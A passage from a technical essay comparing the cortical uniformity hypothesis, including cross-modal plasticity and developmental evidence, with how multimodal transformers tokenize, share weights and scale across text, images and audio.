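In humans, V1 becomes distinct well before birth. Biologists have two main hypotheses about how areas arise. According to the protomap hypothesis, chemical gradients give each cell that produces neurons a position on a map, and the cell passes that position on to its neurons. According to the protocortex hypothesis, the cortex begins as a uniform sheet, and outside influences, chiefly the fibres from the thalamus, later divide it into areas.

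In *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 18 million cells from fetal brains. Most areas blended gradually into one another, but a sharp boundary separated V1 from V2, the neighbouring visual area, by the 20th week of pregnancy. *Combined somatic mutation and transcriptome analysis reveals region-specific differences in clonal architecture* traced families of cells through their shared mutations and found that the families spread less freely across this border than elsewhere.

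The boundary between V1 and V2 exists before the fetus has seen anything, so visual experience cannot have created it, though signals or fibres from the thalamus might have helped. It is the sharpest boundary in the fetal cortex, but both areas process vision, and few people would expect them to learn by different methods. Areas with the most dissimilar jobs mostly lack sharp boundaries between them. An early difference in cell types also does not show that V1 can do anything useful before it learns, so V1 could still learn from scratch.

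### One method with different settings

Defenders of uniformity accept most of these measurements. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who has long promoted Mountcastle's idea, says that Mountcastle knew areas varied and that the issue is how much they have in common. Steven Byrnes calls the variations hyperparameters, the engineering term for settings chosen before training. He also allows for loss functions and wiring plans that differ across the cortex.

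Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tried to derive each of the ten computations on the list from one algorithm. In his account, the cortex builds small models that predict which inputs, and which other models, are active. Compatible models can combine, so models of "purple" and "jar" can form a model of a purple jar. He suggests that working memory is just the gradual fading of a recently active model. His example of variable binding is the sentence "You jump", where one model predicts that "you" is a noun, another that "jump" is a verb, and a third that the noun comes first and is the subject.

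That example avoids the hard case. "You jump" has one noun and one verb, so neither word can end up in the wrong role, as "dog" and "cat" can when a sentence contains both. Byrnes later added a warning that the article contains mistakes and confusions. The article is better evidence that a single algorithm might cover the list than that the one it describes does.

Transformers make the general strategy more credible because they can keep track of who chased whom using one kind of layer repeated many times. But engineers built several operations into that layer, including one that lets each token draw on selected others and one that keeps the numbers in a useful range. These resemble the routing and gain control on Marcus and colleagues' list. The cortex could likewise be uniform and still contain different building blocks, if every area had all of them.

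Byrnes has since argued from anatomy that the older, three-layered cortex and the six-layered kind run related algorithms. The first changes into the second through a series of intermediate forms. He reasons that these forms would be useless if the algorithms were unrelated, just as a program halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles would be useless. By contrast, engineers can gradually shrink some parts of a neural network to nothing, and the network works at every stage.

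Gradual changes in tissue can still produce large changes in what a circuit does. Take a simplified group of neurons whose activity r fades by itself but receives some of its own output back. If w is the strength of this feedback and τ is the time the neurons take to fade without it, then after the input stops

r(t) = r(0) · e^(−(1 − w)t/τ).

The activity lasts about τ/(1 − w). If τ is 20 milliseconds, a feedback strength w of 0.5 gives 40 milliseconds, which might suit a sensory area that has to keep up with a changing scene. A strength of 0.99 gives two seconds, which is long enough to hold something in mind, and at a strength of 1 the activity never fades.

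Frontal cortex has more excitatory loops than primary sensory cortex, and its activity lasts longer. On Byrnes's view, w is a setting and both areas run the same method, whereas Marcus and colleagues see holding information and responding to a changing scene as different computations. The two sides could agree on every fact about this circuit and still disagree about whether to call these different computations. Marcus and colleagues themselves cite a proposed circuit that picks out the largest of its inputs at some settings and performs different operations at others.

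If each side has to make predictions, the dispute is no longer only about words. The term "hyperparameter" explains little if it can cover any difference that anatomists find, and Byrnes uses it broadly enough to include different wiring plans. A convolutional network and a transformer can both learn by gradient descent, but engineers regard them as different designs.

One test is whether a model of one cortical area can be adapted to another. Suppose researchers had a model that predicted how V1 changes with experience. If adjusting a few parameters let it predict how prefrontal cortex changes, the two areas would run the same algorithm with different settings. If it needed new kinds of components or a new learning rule, the areas would run different algorithms in any useful sense. Cell atlases cannot provide this test because they record which genes are active, not how connections change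 during learning.

A second test would swap the functions of two areas. Byrnes predicted that visual cortex connected to the nerves for movement could control movement, though not quite as well as motor cortex does. A moderate loss of skill would favour his view. The result would favour separate building blocks if visual cortex learned simple movements normally but could never learn sequences, even with extensive training.

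### Stronger old connections or specialization by task

So far, this report has treated cross-modal plasticity mainly as evidence that a cortical area can learn a new function, but under two other interpretations, the function is not new.

Makin and Krakauer argue that such plasticity strengthens connections and abilities that the area already had. They count a change as reorganization only if the area receives a new input, performs a computation absent from the normal brain, and affects behaviour by doing so. They apply this standard to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments, which closed one eye of newborn kittens. Months later, nearly all the cells in V1 responded only to the open eye. Most cells in a normal cat's V1 already respond to both eyes, so the open eye needed only to strengthen inputs it had from the start, although textbooks often say that it took over territory from the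 closed eye.

The ferrets are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain, because surgery did create a new input. They accept that the rewired auditory cortex helped the animals see. But they point out that the animals had to detect lights, which did not require the cells' new preferences for particular angles. Auditory cortex already detects signals. The original experimenters thought the simplest explanation was that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the modality. On this reading, the ferrets are evidence of uniformity among primary sensory areas but provide little evidence about the rest of the cortex.

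Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Roy Hamilton made the best-known version of this argument in *The metamodal organization of the brain* (2001). They proposed that cortical areas specialize in tasks rather than senses. An area might work out where things are or how they move, using any sense that supplies the right information. It would seem visual in most people because sight usually provides the best information for its task.

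Several findings fit this argument well. Xiao and colleagues describe a region that responds to visible motion in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Deaf cats detect visible motion better than hearing cats do, and *The Cross-Modal Effects of Sensory Deprivation on Spatial and Temporal Processes* reports that this advantage depends on the cortical area that normally processes moving sounds.

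The pattern may even extend to V1. *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary 'visual' cortex* (Norman and Thaler, 2019) studied blind people who find their way by listening to echoes. Their V1 mapped the locations of sounds much as V1 in sighted people maps visual space, and the resemblance was closer in people who were better at echolocation.

Specialization by task makes it harder to explain why language and arithmetic also activate the visual cortex of people born blind, since neither is an obvious substitute for anything that visual cortex does in sighted people. According to a third account, which Xiao and colleagues call the cognitively pluripotent hypothesis, young cortex can take on a wide range of functions, and its connections determine which ones it acquires. If signals from the eyes never arrive, signals from the frontal cortex and language areas may dominate.

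The two accounts make different predictions about connections in blind people, and there is some evidence for each. Connections within the visual cortex keep much of the layout of a normal visual map, even in people born without eyes, which fits specialization by task. But the visual cortex also becomes more closely coupled to frontal and language networks, which fits pluripotency.

Each account corresponds to a different kind of artificial network.

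| Account | What visual cortex does in a blind person | Closest artificial equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger old connections | Responds more to non-visual signals that it always received | A network already trained on several modalities, with one input silent and others amplified |
| Specialization by task | Performs its usual operation on data from another sense | One set of weights for all modalities, divided into parts with different jobs |
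| Cognitive pluripotency | Learns whatever its available inputs support | One architecture trained from the start on different data |

Only pluripotency closely matches the argument that Ng and Cannell drew from the ferret experiments. If areas specialize by task, each does the same job whichever sense supplies its input, so the brain would have modality-agnostic parts without a uniform cortex. Evidence that an area can switch senses therefore does not show that it could switch from recognizing objects to planning.

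Bock and Fine (2014), in *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals*, make the link with networks explicit. They compare the cortex to a mixture of experts, a network in which a learned router, or gate, divides the work among many sub-networks. In the early version they use, the output for an input x is

g₁(x)·y₁ + g₂(x)·y₂ + … + gₙ(x)·yₙ,

where y₁ to yₙ are the answers of the experts and the gate sets the weights g₁ to gₙ, which sum to one. The gate also guides training so that the experts come to handle different tasks.

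The visual cortex of blind people responds more than usual to sound and touch, yet its activity is less correlated than usual with activity in the areas for hearing and touch. This could be because the areas compete for tasks as experts do, so that visual cortex takes over some of the work and the other areas do something else. The comparison doesn't settle whether the specialization is innate, because experts in an artificial network can start with the same design and become specialized only through training.

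### Could the brain send signals to intact areas?

A reader of Cannell's essay raised a different objection to the rewiring studies. In all of them, the areas that normally do each job remained intact, so the brain might learn to route the new signals to those areas. The rewired area would then not have to learn anything.

Cannell replied that the experimenters had measured the areas directly, with electrodes in the ferrets and with brain scans in blind people who use echoes. These measurements show that an area is active, but not that the task depends on it. The lesions are better evidence for the ferrets, because they showed that the animals needed the rewired auditory cortex to detect the lights. No comparable experiment exists for human echolocators, so the routing objection remains somewhat plausible for them.

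The same reader asked why, if the cortex is general-purpose, other areas do not take over the work of a missing one, and why specialized areas appear in nearly the same places in everyone. When an artificial network is trained several times from different random weights, a given function can end up in different units each time. Cannell answered that connections in the brain take up space and cause delays, so each function has a best location, usually determined by where its inputs arrive. He also said that people do recover from serious brain damage, but slowly, because they have to relearn everything.

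The location argument is plausible for V1 and A1. The evidence on recovery is less favourable to Cannell. Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities, even though their brains are at their most plastic. Some of these children develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, which usually dominates language, but their language activity appears in the matching areas on the right. Those areas are also active during language in people without brain damage, so this looks more like strengthening areas already involved in language than recruiting general-purpose tissue. However, strokes also destroy connections, and a general learner cannot take over a function if the signals it needs never reach it.

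Another reader proposed a test that would avoid some of these difficulties. Experimenters would give a brain a sense that none of its ancestors had and see whether it used that sense as naturally as sight or hearing. Swapping sight and hearing cannot rule out Zhu's rival explanation, in which visual input activates an innate visual program wherever it arrives, but evolution could not have prepared a program for an entirely new sense. The reader expected the brain to fail, noting that people can learn echolocation but not as bats do it. Cannell replied that experimenters had already run such tests, and the reader objected that they had only remapped existing senses.

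The reader's objection is fair, because a device that presents camera images on the tongue still delivers a picture, and echoes still arrive as sound. A belt that buzzed on the side facing north would supply new information, but through touch. A stricter test would send signals directly into a newborn animal's thalamus, in patterns unlike those of any natural sense, and compare how well it learned from them with how well normal animals learn from sight or hearing. Success would be strong evidence against innate programs for each sense. But if the signals went only to a primary sensory area, the test would not show whether prefrontal cortex could also learn from them.

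## How text, images and sound are converted for one transformer

A transformer that learns from pictures or sounds receives them as tokens, each a fixed-length list of numbers. Engineers decide how to convert the picture or sound into these lists. Some critics therefore argue that transformers look general only because engineers first convert each modality into tokens.

### The translation objection

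Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that engineers had a design that worked for language and recoded images and sounds to fit it. "An image patch is not a word," Seol writes, and treating both as items in a sequence may produce useful models without capturing the structure of either. Seol says that transformers lack most of the convolutional network's bias towards local patterns and compensate with far more training data. They spread, in Seol's view, because graphics chips are fast at the large, regular matrix multiplications they need, so their popularity is poor evidence about the brain. Seol thinks the transformer resembles the hippocampus, which links items in memory, more than it resembles the cortex as a whole.

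Seol recommends building separate modules with different designs for vision, hearing, memory and control. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, similarly proposes a specialist encoder to convert each modality. The encoders feed a shared space that combines their results, and a controller chooses which modules to use. Luthra's main objection to large single networks is that they are opaque and brittle.

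The objection combines two complaints. The first is that the translation does the difficult work, so the shared network gets too much credit. If so, performance should collapse when engineers remove the translation. The second is that the translation discards useful structure, such as which pixels are neighbours. In that case, the network can still learn but should need more data or computing power. Seol mostly makes the second complaint. Judging either one requires knowing what the translation consists of.

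### From words, pixels and sound to tokens

A program splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so "supermarket" may become "super" and "market". The models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have a vocabulary of about 262,000 pieces. The network stores a learned list of numbers for each piece and looks it up whenever the piece occurs.

Images have no vocabulary. The standard method comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who cut each image into square patches and gave them to a transformer as a sequence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels makes 14 rows of 14 patches if each patch measures 16 by 16, which gives 196 tokens. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is a list p of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network turns it into a token t by multiplying it by a matrix W and adding a list s that marks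 the patch's position:

t = Wp + s.

The transformer uses the same W for every patch and learns W along with its other weights. Engineers choose the patch size but do not describe edges or objects for it.

A sound recording is a long list of air-pressure values. Engineers can cut it into short stretches and multiply each by a matrix, as with patches. Or they can first compute a spectrogram, which gives the energy in each band of frequencies from moment to moment, and cut that up instead. The number of tokens per second varies between systems. At 40 tokens a second, ten seconds of audio gives 400 tokens, while one Gemma 4 model takes in 40 milliseconds (640 pressure values) at a time, which gives 250.

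Someone who asks a short question about a picture and a recording might therefore give the transformer this sequence:

| Input | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Question of 12 word pieces | one token per piece | 12 |
| Image of 224 × 224 pixels | (224 ÷ 16)² | 196 |
| Ten seconds of audio | 10 × 40 | 400 |
| Whole sequence | 12 + 196 + 400 | 608 |

Patches also greatly reduce computation. If every token can draw on every other, each layer compares 608 × 608 pairs, or about 370,000. With one token per pixel, the image alone would have 50,176 tokens and require about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer.

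### Attention and order

The comparisons take place in an operation called attention. Let X be a table with one row for each token. As Khan, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers in Vision*, explain, the network multiplies X by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then calculates

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and the score is high when one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax turns each row of scores into one token's mixing weights, and multiplying by V applies those weights to the tokens' values.

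Nothing in the formula depends on a token's place in the sequence. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives a short proof of what follows. Let P be a matrix that reorders the rows of X. The queries, keys and values all change order in the same way, so the scores become PQKᵀPᵀ. Softmax works on each row separately, so if A is the original table of weights, the new one is PAPᵀ. Multiplying by the reordered values PV gives

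PAPᵀPV = PAV = PZ,

because Pᵀ undoes P. Reordering the tokens has only reordered the outputs. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the proof to a whole transformer, since each layer passes the same property on to the next.

Without information about position, a transformer gives the token for "dog" the same output in "the dog chases the cat" as in "the cat chases the dog", and it treats an image as an unordered collection of patches. The proofs assume that every token can draw on every other. Language models usually let each token draw only on earlier ones, which provides some information about order, but engineers normally supply position as well.

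Designers have to decide what "position" means for each modality. A word has a place in a line of text, an image patch has a row and a column, and a slice of sound has a time. The Gemma 4 model that takes in raw sound adds two-dimensional coordinates to its image patches but nothing extra to its audio tokens, because their order in the sequence already gives their timing.

### Perceiver and the scrambled images

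In *Perceiver*, Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce these built-in assumptions. Their network used all 50,176 pixels directly instead of image patches. To limit the computation, it drew information from every pixel into each of 512 separate lists of numbers, which took about 26 million comparisons, and then processed the lists with an ordinary transformer. The best version returned to the pixels eight times. Each pixel carried a tag made of sine and cosine waves that encoded its row and column.

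To test how much other designs relied on image layout, the group rearranged the pixels of every picture in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in the same way. They attached the position tags beforehand, so each pixel kept its original coordinates. Networks trained on these pictures could work out the layout from the tags but not from which pixels were next to each other.

| Network | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on scrambled images |
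|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| Vision Transformer with 16 × 16 patches | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Plain transformer on images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Perceiver with wave-based position tags | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Perceiver with learned position tags | 70.9% | 70.9% |

Because of the mathematics of attention, the scores in the last three rows would have stayed the same under any rearrangement. The 78.0% is more informative, because a network with no image grid in its architecture matched networks designed for images. The Vision Transformer lost 15 points, which suggests that cutting an image into patches helps a network. The patches build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and scrambling made that assumption false.

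The wave-based tags also contain information about images, because they give each pixel's position on a flat surface. When the group replaced them with tags that started at random and were learned during training, accuracy was 70.9%, seven points lower. That version read the pixels only once, because training was unstable with eight passes, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the tags alone. Still, the network learned to classify most of the pictures without being given the layout of the pixels.

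The way sound was converted hardly affected Perceiver's score. On a large collection of audio clips, it scored 38.4 with spectrograms and 38.3 with the raw waveform cut into short segments. If the model had relied on spectrograms for the difficult part of the processing, its score should have fallen much further without them.

Perceiver still had several modality-specific parts. The group used one-, two- or three-dimensional position tags depending on the data, cut video into small blocks, and applied different distortions to images and sounds during training to prevent memorization. When they combined sound and video, they also tagged each input with its modality. They usually trained a new network for each kind of data, so Perceiver belongs mainly in the same-architecture grade.

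### Meta-Transformer's twelve modalities

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Transformer*, used one set of weights for twelve modalities, including text, images, sound, video, X-rays, three-dimensional shapes, molecules and motion-sensor readings. They trained a Vision Transformer on about two billion images and then froze its weights. For each new modality they trained only a tokenizer, which converted the data into tokens, and a head, a small network that turned the transformer's output into an answer.

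| Task | Shared network, frozen | Best specialist in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying 3D shapes | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Classifying chest X-rays | 94.1% | 96.3% |
| Recognizing spoken commands | 78.3% | 98.1% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 54.6% | 96.0% |
| Recognizing actions in video | 46.6% | 99.6% |

The objection that performance comes from the tokenizer rather than the shared network applies strongly to 3D shapes, the new kind of data with the best result. The tokenizer for 3D shapes picks out representative points, groups each with its nearest neighbours and summarizes the groups, so it captures much of the geometry before the shared network receives any input. A control that kept the same tokenizer and head but gave the network between them random frozen weights would show how much the shared network contributed. X-rays are already images and used the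 ordinary image tokenizer. On text, where the tokenizer supplies little beyond word pieces, the frozen network judged sentiment only slightly better than chance.

When Zhang and colleagues allowed the shared weights to change, accuracy rose to 81.3% on sentiment and 97.0% on spoken commands. But each task then had its own version of the weights, so the network was no longer shared in the same sense. It kept its modality-specific parts in both cases. For images, the group simplified the position information by numbering the patches in a single line and letting the network learn how to use the numbers. Supplying rows and columns instead brought little improvement.

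### Removing the separate encoder

Many recent models depend on more conversion than Perceiver did. A typical multimodal language model receives images through a vision encoder already trained on a vast number of pictures, often with captions. Most Gemma 4 models have an encoder with 150 million or 550 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The encoder extracts a lot of information about a picture's contents before the language model receives any tokens, so some of the system's understanding of the picture comes from the encoder.

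The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder. Google DeepMind replaced the vision encoder with a single matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters, which converts patches of 48 by 48 pixels for the transformer. It also removed the audio encoder, and a second matrix converts slices of raw sound. The patch size, the length of the sound slices, the two matrices and the image coordinates are still specific to a modality. After this conversion, the same weights process text, images and sound.

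Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, measured how removing the vision encoder affects performance. They trained two families of models, in 11 sizes, on the same data and with the same number of tokens per image. One family had a pretrained vision encoder of roughly 400 million parameters, and the other had only a simple conversion of image patches. The two families performed almost identically on plain text, but the models without an encoder did worse on text that accompanied images at every amount of computation tested. At the largest amount, about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, they needed roughly 1.6 times as much computation as the models with an encoder to reach the same loss.

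The gap narrowed as the budgets grew. The group described each family's loss L after an amount of computation C with the formula

L = E + K · C^(−γ),

where E is a floor that no amount of training can remove and K is a constant. The exponent γ was 0.378 without the encoder and 0.300 with it, so doubling the computation removed about 23% of the avoidable loss in one family and 19% in the other. If these trends continue, the models without an encoder will catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. That is six times the largest budget in the experiment, but less than a thousandth of the roughly 10²⁵ operations used to train a recent flagship model. The forecast assumes that both families have the same floor E. It also varies by subject. Scientific questions with simple diagrams come close to parity within the tested range, while captioning photographs and reading text in images lag far behind.

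In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained models with a single conversion layer for images, using 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. They varied the data mixture but did not compare models with and without an encoder, so their results do not show how much an encoder contributes.

Results for sound are less consistent. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) cites a speech transcription test in which Gemma 4 12B had an error rate of 23.9%, while two smaller Gemma models with audio encoders had rates below 12%. In Google DeepMind's own tests of translating speech into English, the 12B model performed about as well as the better of those smaller models.

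Harwath and colleagues also examined what had replaced the encoders in Gemma 4 12B. They gave it 1,000 speech recordings, varying the text and pictures that accompanied each one. Through the first 12 of its 48 layers, the model's representation of the speech hardly changed when the text and pictures did. They then processed the text, image and sound of 1,142 questions separately in the early layers and combined them later. Accuracy stayed near its normal 40% if they combined them by layer 12, but fell to the 25% expected from guessing if they waited until much later. The early layers could combine modalities, but they mostly process each one separately, as encoders would.

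The model also learned its own version of a spectrogram from raw air pressure. By the third layer, its representation closely matched the energy in different frequency bands. Information about speech sounds peaked at layer 8 and about words at layer 9, and information about the meaning of whole sentences grew from layer 10. When the group trained small networks to imitate the first 12 layers on sound alone, one with about 7% as many parameters kept most of the performance.

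These results are evidence against the claim that transformers handle several modalities only because engineers translate the inputs for them, since the network can learn most of the translation itself. But Seol's complaint about lost structure still applies, because learning the translation took extra computation and worked less well for detailed perception. Letting image patches attend to one another in both directions, which text tokens did not do, also helped the image models slightly, and the benefit grew with scale.

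Seol could add that the network still developed specialized early processing. Chen, Ni and colleagues found a similar tendency in their mixture-of-experts models, which sent image tokens to a narrower set of experts when there was no encoder. Seol dismisses such experts as clones because they differ only in their weights. A defender of cortical uniformity can accept that description, since the hypothesis allows identical parts to learn different functions.

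### Sense organs as translators

Defenders of the analogy can also reply that the nervous system converts sensory input before it reaches the cortex. The human retina compares the light at neighbouring points and condenses the signals of about 100 million receptors into roughly a million nerve fibres. The cochlea sorts sound by frequency, much as a spectrogram does, and the thalamus processes both kinds of signal again before they reach the cortex. The rewired ferrets still had retinas to process light before the signals reached the cortex. If converting the input first disqualifies transformers as general learners, it disqualifies the rewired cortex too.

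Brains also supply information about position. Jaegle and colleagues compare Perceiver's tags to "labelled lines" in the nervous system, where the active fibre indicates which sense a signal comes from and where it arose. A transformer's need for position information is therefore no reason to think it is less general than cortex.

Whether input conversion is comparable to the work of the sense organs depends on how much processing it does. Multiplying an image patch by one matrix is simpler than anything the retina does, and Gemma 4 12B had to learn a frequency analysis that the ear performs before signals reach the brain. These models therefore start from less processed input than the cortex does. A pretrained vision encoder, however, does more than a retina, because it has learned to distinguish objects and scenes, which in the brain is largely done by visual cortex. A language model attached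 to such an encoder is more like a brain whose visual cortex developed separately, so it is little evidence that one learner can handle both vision and language.

The reply also weakens the evidence from brains. The more the sense organs and thalamus prepare a signal, the less flexible the cortex needs to be to use it. Eyes and ears both send the brain electrical impulses along orderly sets of fibres, so the rewired auditory cortex received unfamiliar content in a fairly familiar format.

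The analogy is weakest for spatial order. Perceiver performs just as well on shuffled pixels, as long as each pixel keeps its position tag. Cortical neurons make many of their connections with nearby neurons, so shuffling the fibres from the eye in a fixed way would probably make the cortex do worse, as shuffling the pixels did for the convolutional network. The ferret experiments did not test this, because the rerouted fibres stayed orderly enough to form a map of the retina.

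## What happens when text, images and audio share the same weights

Once pictures and sounds are converted to tokens, one set of weights can process them along with text, but training that improves performance on one modality may worsen it on another. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of shared weights with Gato, a network of 1.2 billion parameters that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. But it matched the average human score on only 23 Atari games, compared with 44 for a specialist network trained on Atari alone. Gato also took images only as input and was never trained to predict them.

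### A joint model for text and images

Many multimodal models start from an already trained language model, which makes it hard to tell how learning from one modality affects another. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead trained transformers from random weights on a mixture of text, video, captioned images and recordings of robots navigating.

Each modality had its own loss function. For text, the network predicted the next token. For images, the group mixed a list of numbers z that described the picture with random noise ε:

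zₜ = (1 − t)ε + tz,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture, and the image loss was the squared error of its prediction. A trained network can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and following its own predictions in small steps. The total loss was the text loss plus three times the image loss.

The group compared these joint models with networks trained only on text or only to generate images from captions. It measured text prediction by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 13 means the network is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The results below are for a budget of 10²¹ operations, and lower is better in both columns.

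| Network | Perplexity on web text | Distance of generated pictures from real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, joint | 13.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary transformer, one modality | 13.6 | 41.5 |
| Mixture of experts, joint | 12.3 | 39.2 |
| Mixture of experts, one modality | 12.0 | 39.8 |

The joint models matched or beat the single-modality ones in every comparison except text prediction with a mixture of experts, where the joint model was slightly worse.

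These networks shared only some of their weights. Images first passed through a frozen encoder already trained on other images. The ordinary transformer also treated text and images differently. Each of its layers applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. Tong and colleagues shared the attention weights but gave text and images separate feed-forward networks, because this worked better than sharing one. Perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and a score for image generation rose from 0.45 to 0.47.

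Full sharing therefore reduced performance, but the experiment does not show how much of the reduction came from conflict between the modalities. Each token still used one feed-forward layer, so computation stayed the same, but the total parameter count rose from 1.5 billion to 2.3 billion. Some of the improvement may come from the extra capacity. A network with two feed-forward layers that each handled a random half of the tokens would have been a useful control.

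Tong and colleagues conclude that captions, rather than pictures, cause much of the decline in text prediction when networks also train on captioned images. Networks that trained on text and uncaptioned video predicted web text slightly better than a network that trained on the same text alone. Adding captioned images made text prediction worse, especially when the captions were less like ordinary web text.

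### How much data each modality needs

Even if two modalities do not interfere with each other, they may need different amounts of data. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger network must train on less data. Tong and colleagues trained networks of several sizes at each amount of compute to find the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew as Cᵃ and the best amount of data as Cᵇ, where a + b = 1. The exponents were a = 0.47 and b = 0.53 for language, and a = 0.37 and b = 0.63 for vision.

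Small differences between these exponents lead to large differences in data requirements as networks grow. If N grows as Cᵃ, then C grows as N^(1/a), and the best amount of data grows as N^(b/a). That gives N^1.13 for language and N^1.70 for vision. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore multiplies the language data needed by 100^1.13, or about 180, and the vision data by 100^1.70, or about 2,500. The ratio of vision data to language data is then about 14 times what it was at 1 billion parameters, and at a trillion parameters it is 51 times.

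A network that shares its weights has only one size, so its designers cannot give both modalities the best balance of model size and training data. They have to train it on too few images or use more compute on text than they would like. A mixture of experts reduces the problem. Its data exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, so the same calculation gives roughly a fivefold rise instead of a 14-fold one.

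Other 2026 studies of joint training found different exponents. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) studied text, images and audio together in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* covers text and images in networks without a pretrained vision encoder.

| Study | Data exponent for text | For images | For audio | What the image loss measures |
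|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary transformer | 0.53 | 0.63 | not tested | Recovering a picture from noise |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | not tested | Recovering a picture from noise |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Predicting image tokens and their captions |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | about 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | not tested | Predicting text that accompanies images |

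The studies also count parameters differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But they vary enough that needing a lot of data is unlikely to be a fixed property of vision. The need seems to depend on the task, and generating an image requires much more detail than describing one.

### Interference among text, images and audio

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much modalities interfere by running 268 training experiments. Their mixture-of-experts networks had 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 billion tokens, in many combinations of text, images and audio. They then fitted a formula for the loss L on each modality:

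L = E + A / [N · e^(c(1 − h))]^α + B / [U · φ · e^(Σ vₖhₖ)]^β.

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- The term with A is the cost of having too few parameters. N is the total number of parameters, and h is the share of training tokens that belong to the modality in question. If c is negative, tokens from other modalities reduce the number of parameters effectively available to this one.
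- The term with B is the cost of having too little data. U is the number of different tokens, and φ accounts for repetition. One pass over the data gives φ = 1. A second pass over the same images was worth only 63% of a pass over new ones, and a third only 23%.
- The sum covers the other modalities. Each has a share hₖ of the training tokens and a coefficient vₖ, which is positive if it helps and negative if it interferes.
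- A, B, α and β are constants fitted separately for each modality.

The fitted coefficients differed greatly. The second column of this table gives the effective number of parameters when a modality supplies 10% of the training tokens.

| Modality affected | Effective parameters at a 10% share | v from text | v from images | v from audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% | – | −0.56 | +0.15, unreliable |
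| Images | 47% | −0.58 | – | +0.13, unreliable |
| Audio | 19% | −0.10 | −0.80 | – |

Sharing weights hurts audio most. One of the group's mixtures had 100 billion tokens of text, 45 billion of images and 5 billion of audio. According to the formula, the audio tokens in that mixture are equivalent to about 3.7 billion tokens in audio-only training, a reduction due mainly to the images. Only about 16% of the network's parameters are effectively available for audio. Through the exponents α and β, these reductions make the parameter term for audio about 80% larger than it would be without sharing, and the data term about 17% larger.

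Audio had no reliable effect on learning from text or images. The coefficients in the last column are slightly positive, but they varied by more than their average when Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the formula without one of the network sizes. In the formula, extra audio still reduces the effective capacity for text and images, because the parameter term counts every token from another modality equally. A version that let each modality take up capacity at its own rate predicted no better, so these experiments don't show whether audio takes up less than the others.

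The formula as a whole predicts well. In three new training runs, eight of nine predicted losses fell within 2.6% of the observed ones. The evidence for the individual interference coefficients is weaker. Removing them from the formula hardly changed the average error, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. Removing the capacity coefficient c raised the average error by 38%. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that modalities compete for parameters than that one modality has particular effects on another.

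Modalities can also compete during training. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) explains that a modality that produces larger weight changes, or learns faster, can dominate the shared weights at the expense of the others. Its remedy is to calculate the changes for images, video, audio, and audio with video in turn, then combine all four before updating the weights. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (2026) describes multiplying each modality's loss by a chosen number to control whether a shared network favours images, video or audio. When Tong and colleagues rebalanced their two losses automatically, the image-generation score rose from 0.570 to 0.612, but perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36.

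### What one modality learns from another

Sharing weights can also help. The coefficient of −0.58 for the effect of text on images combines two tasks with opposite results. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the tasks separately, text helped the network describe images (+0.40) but interfered with generating them (−0.72).

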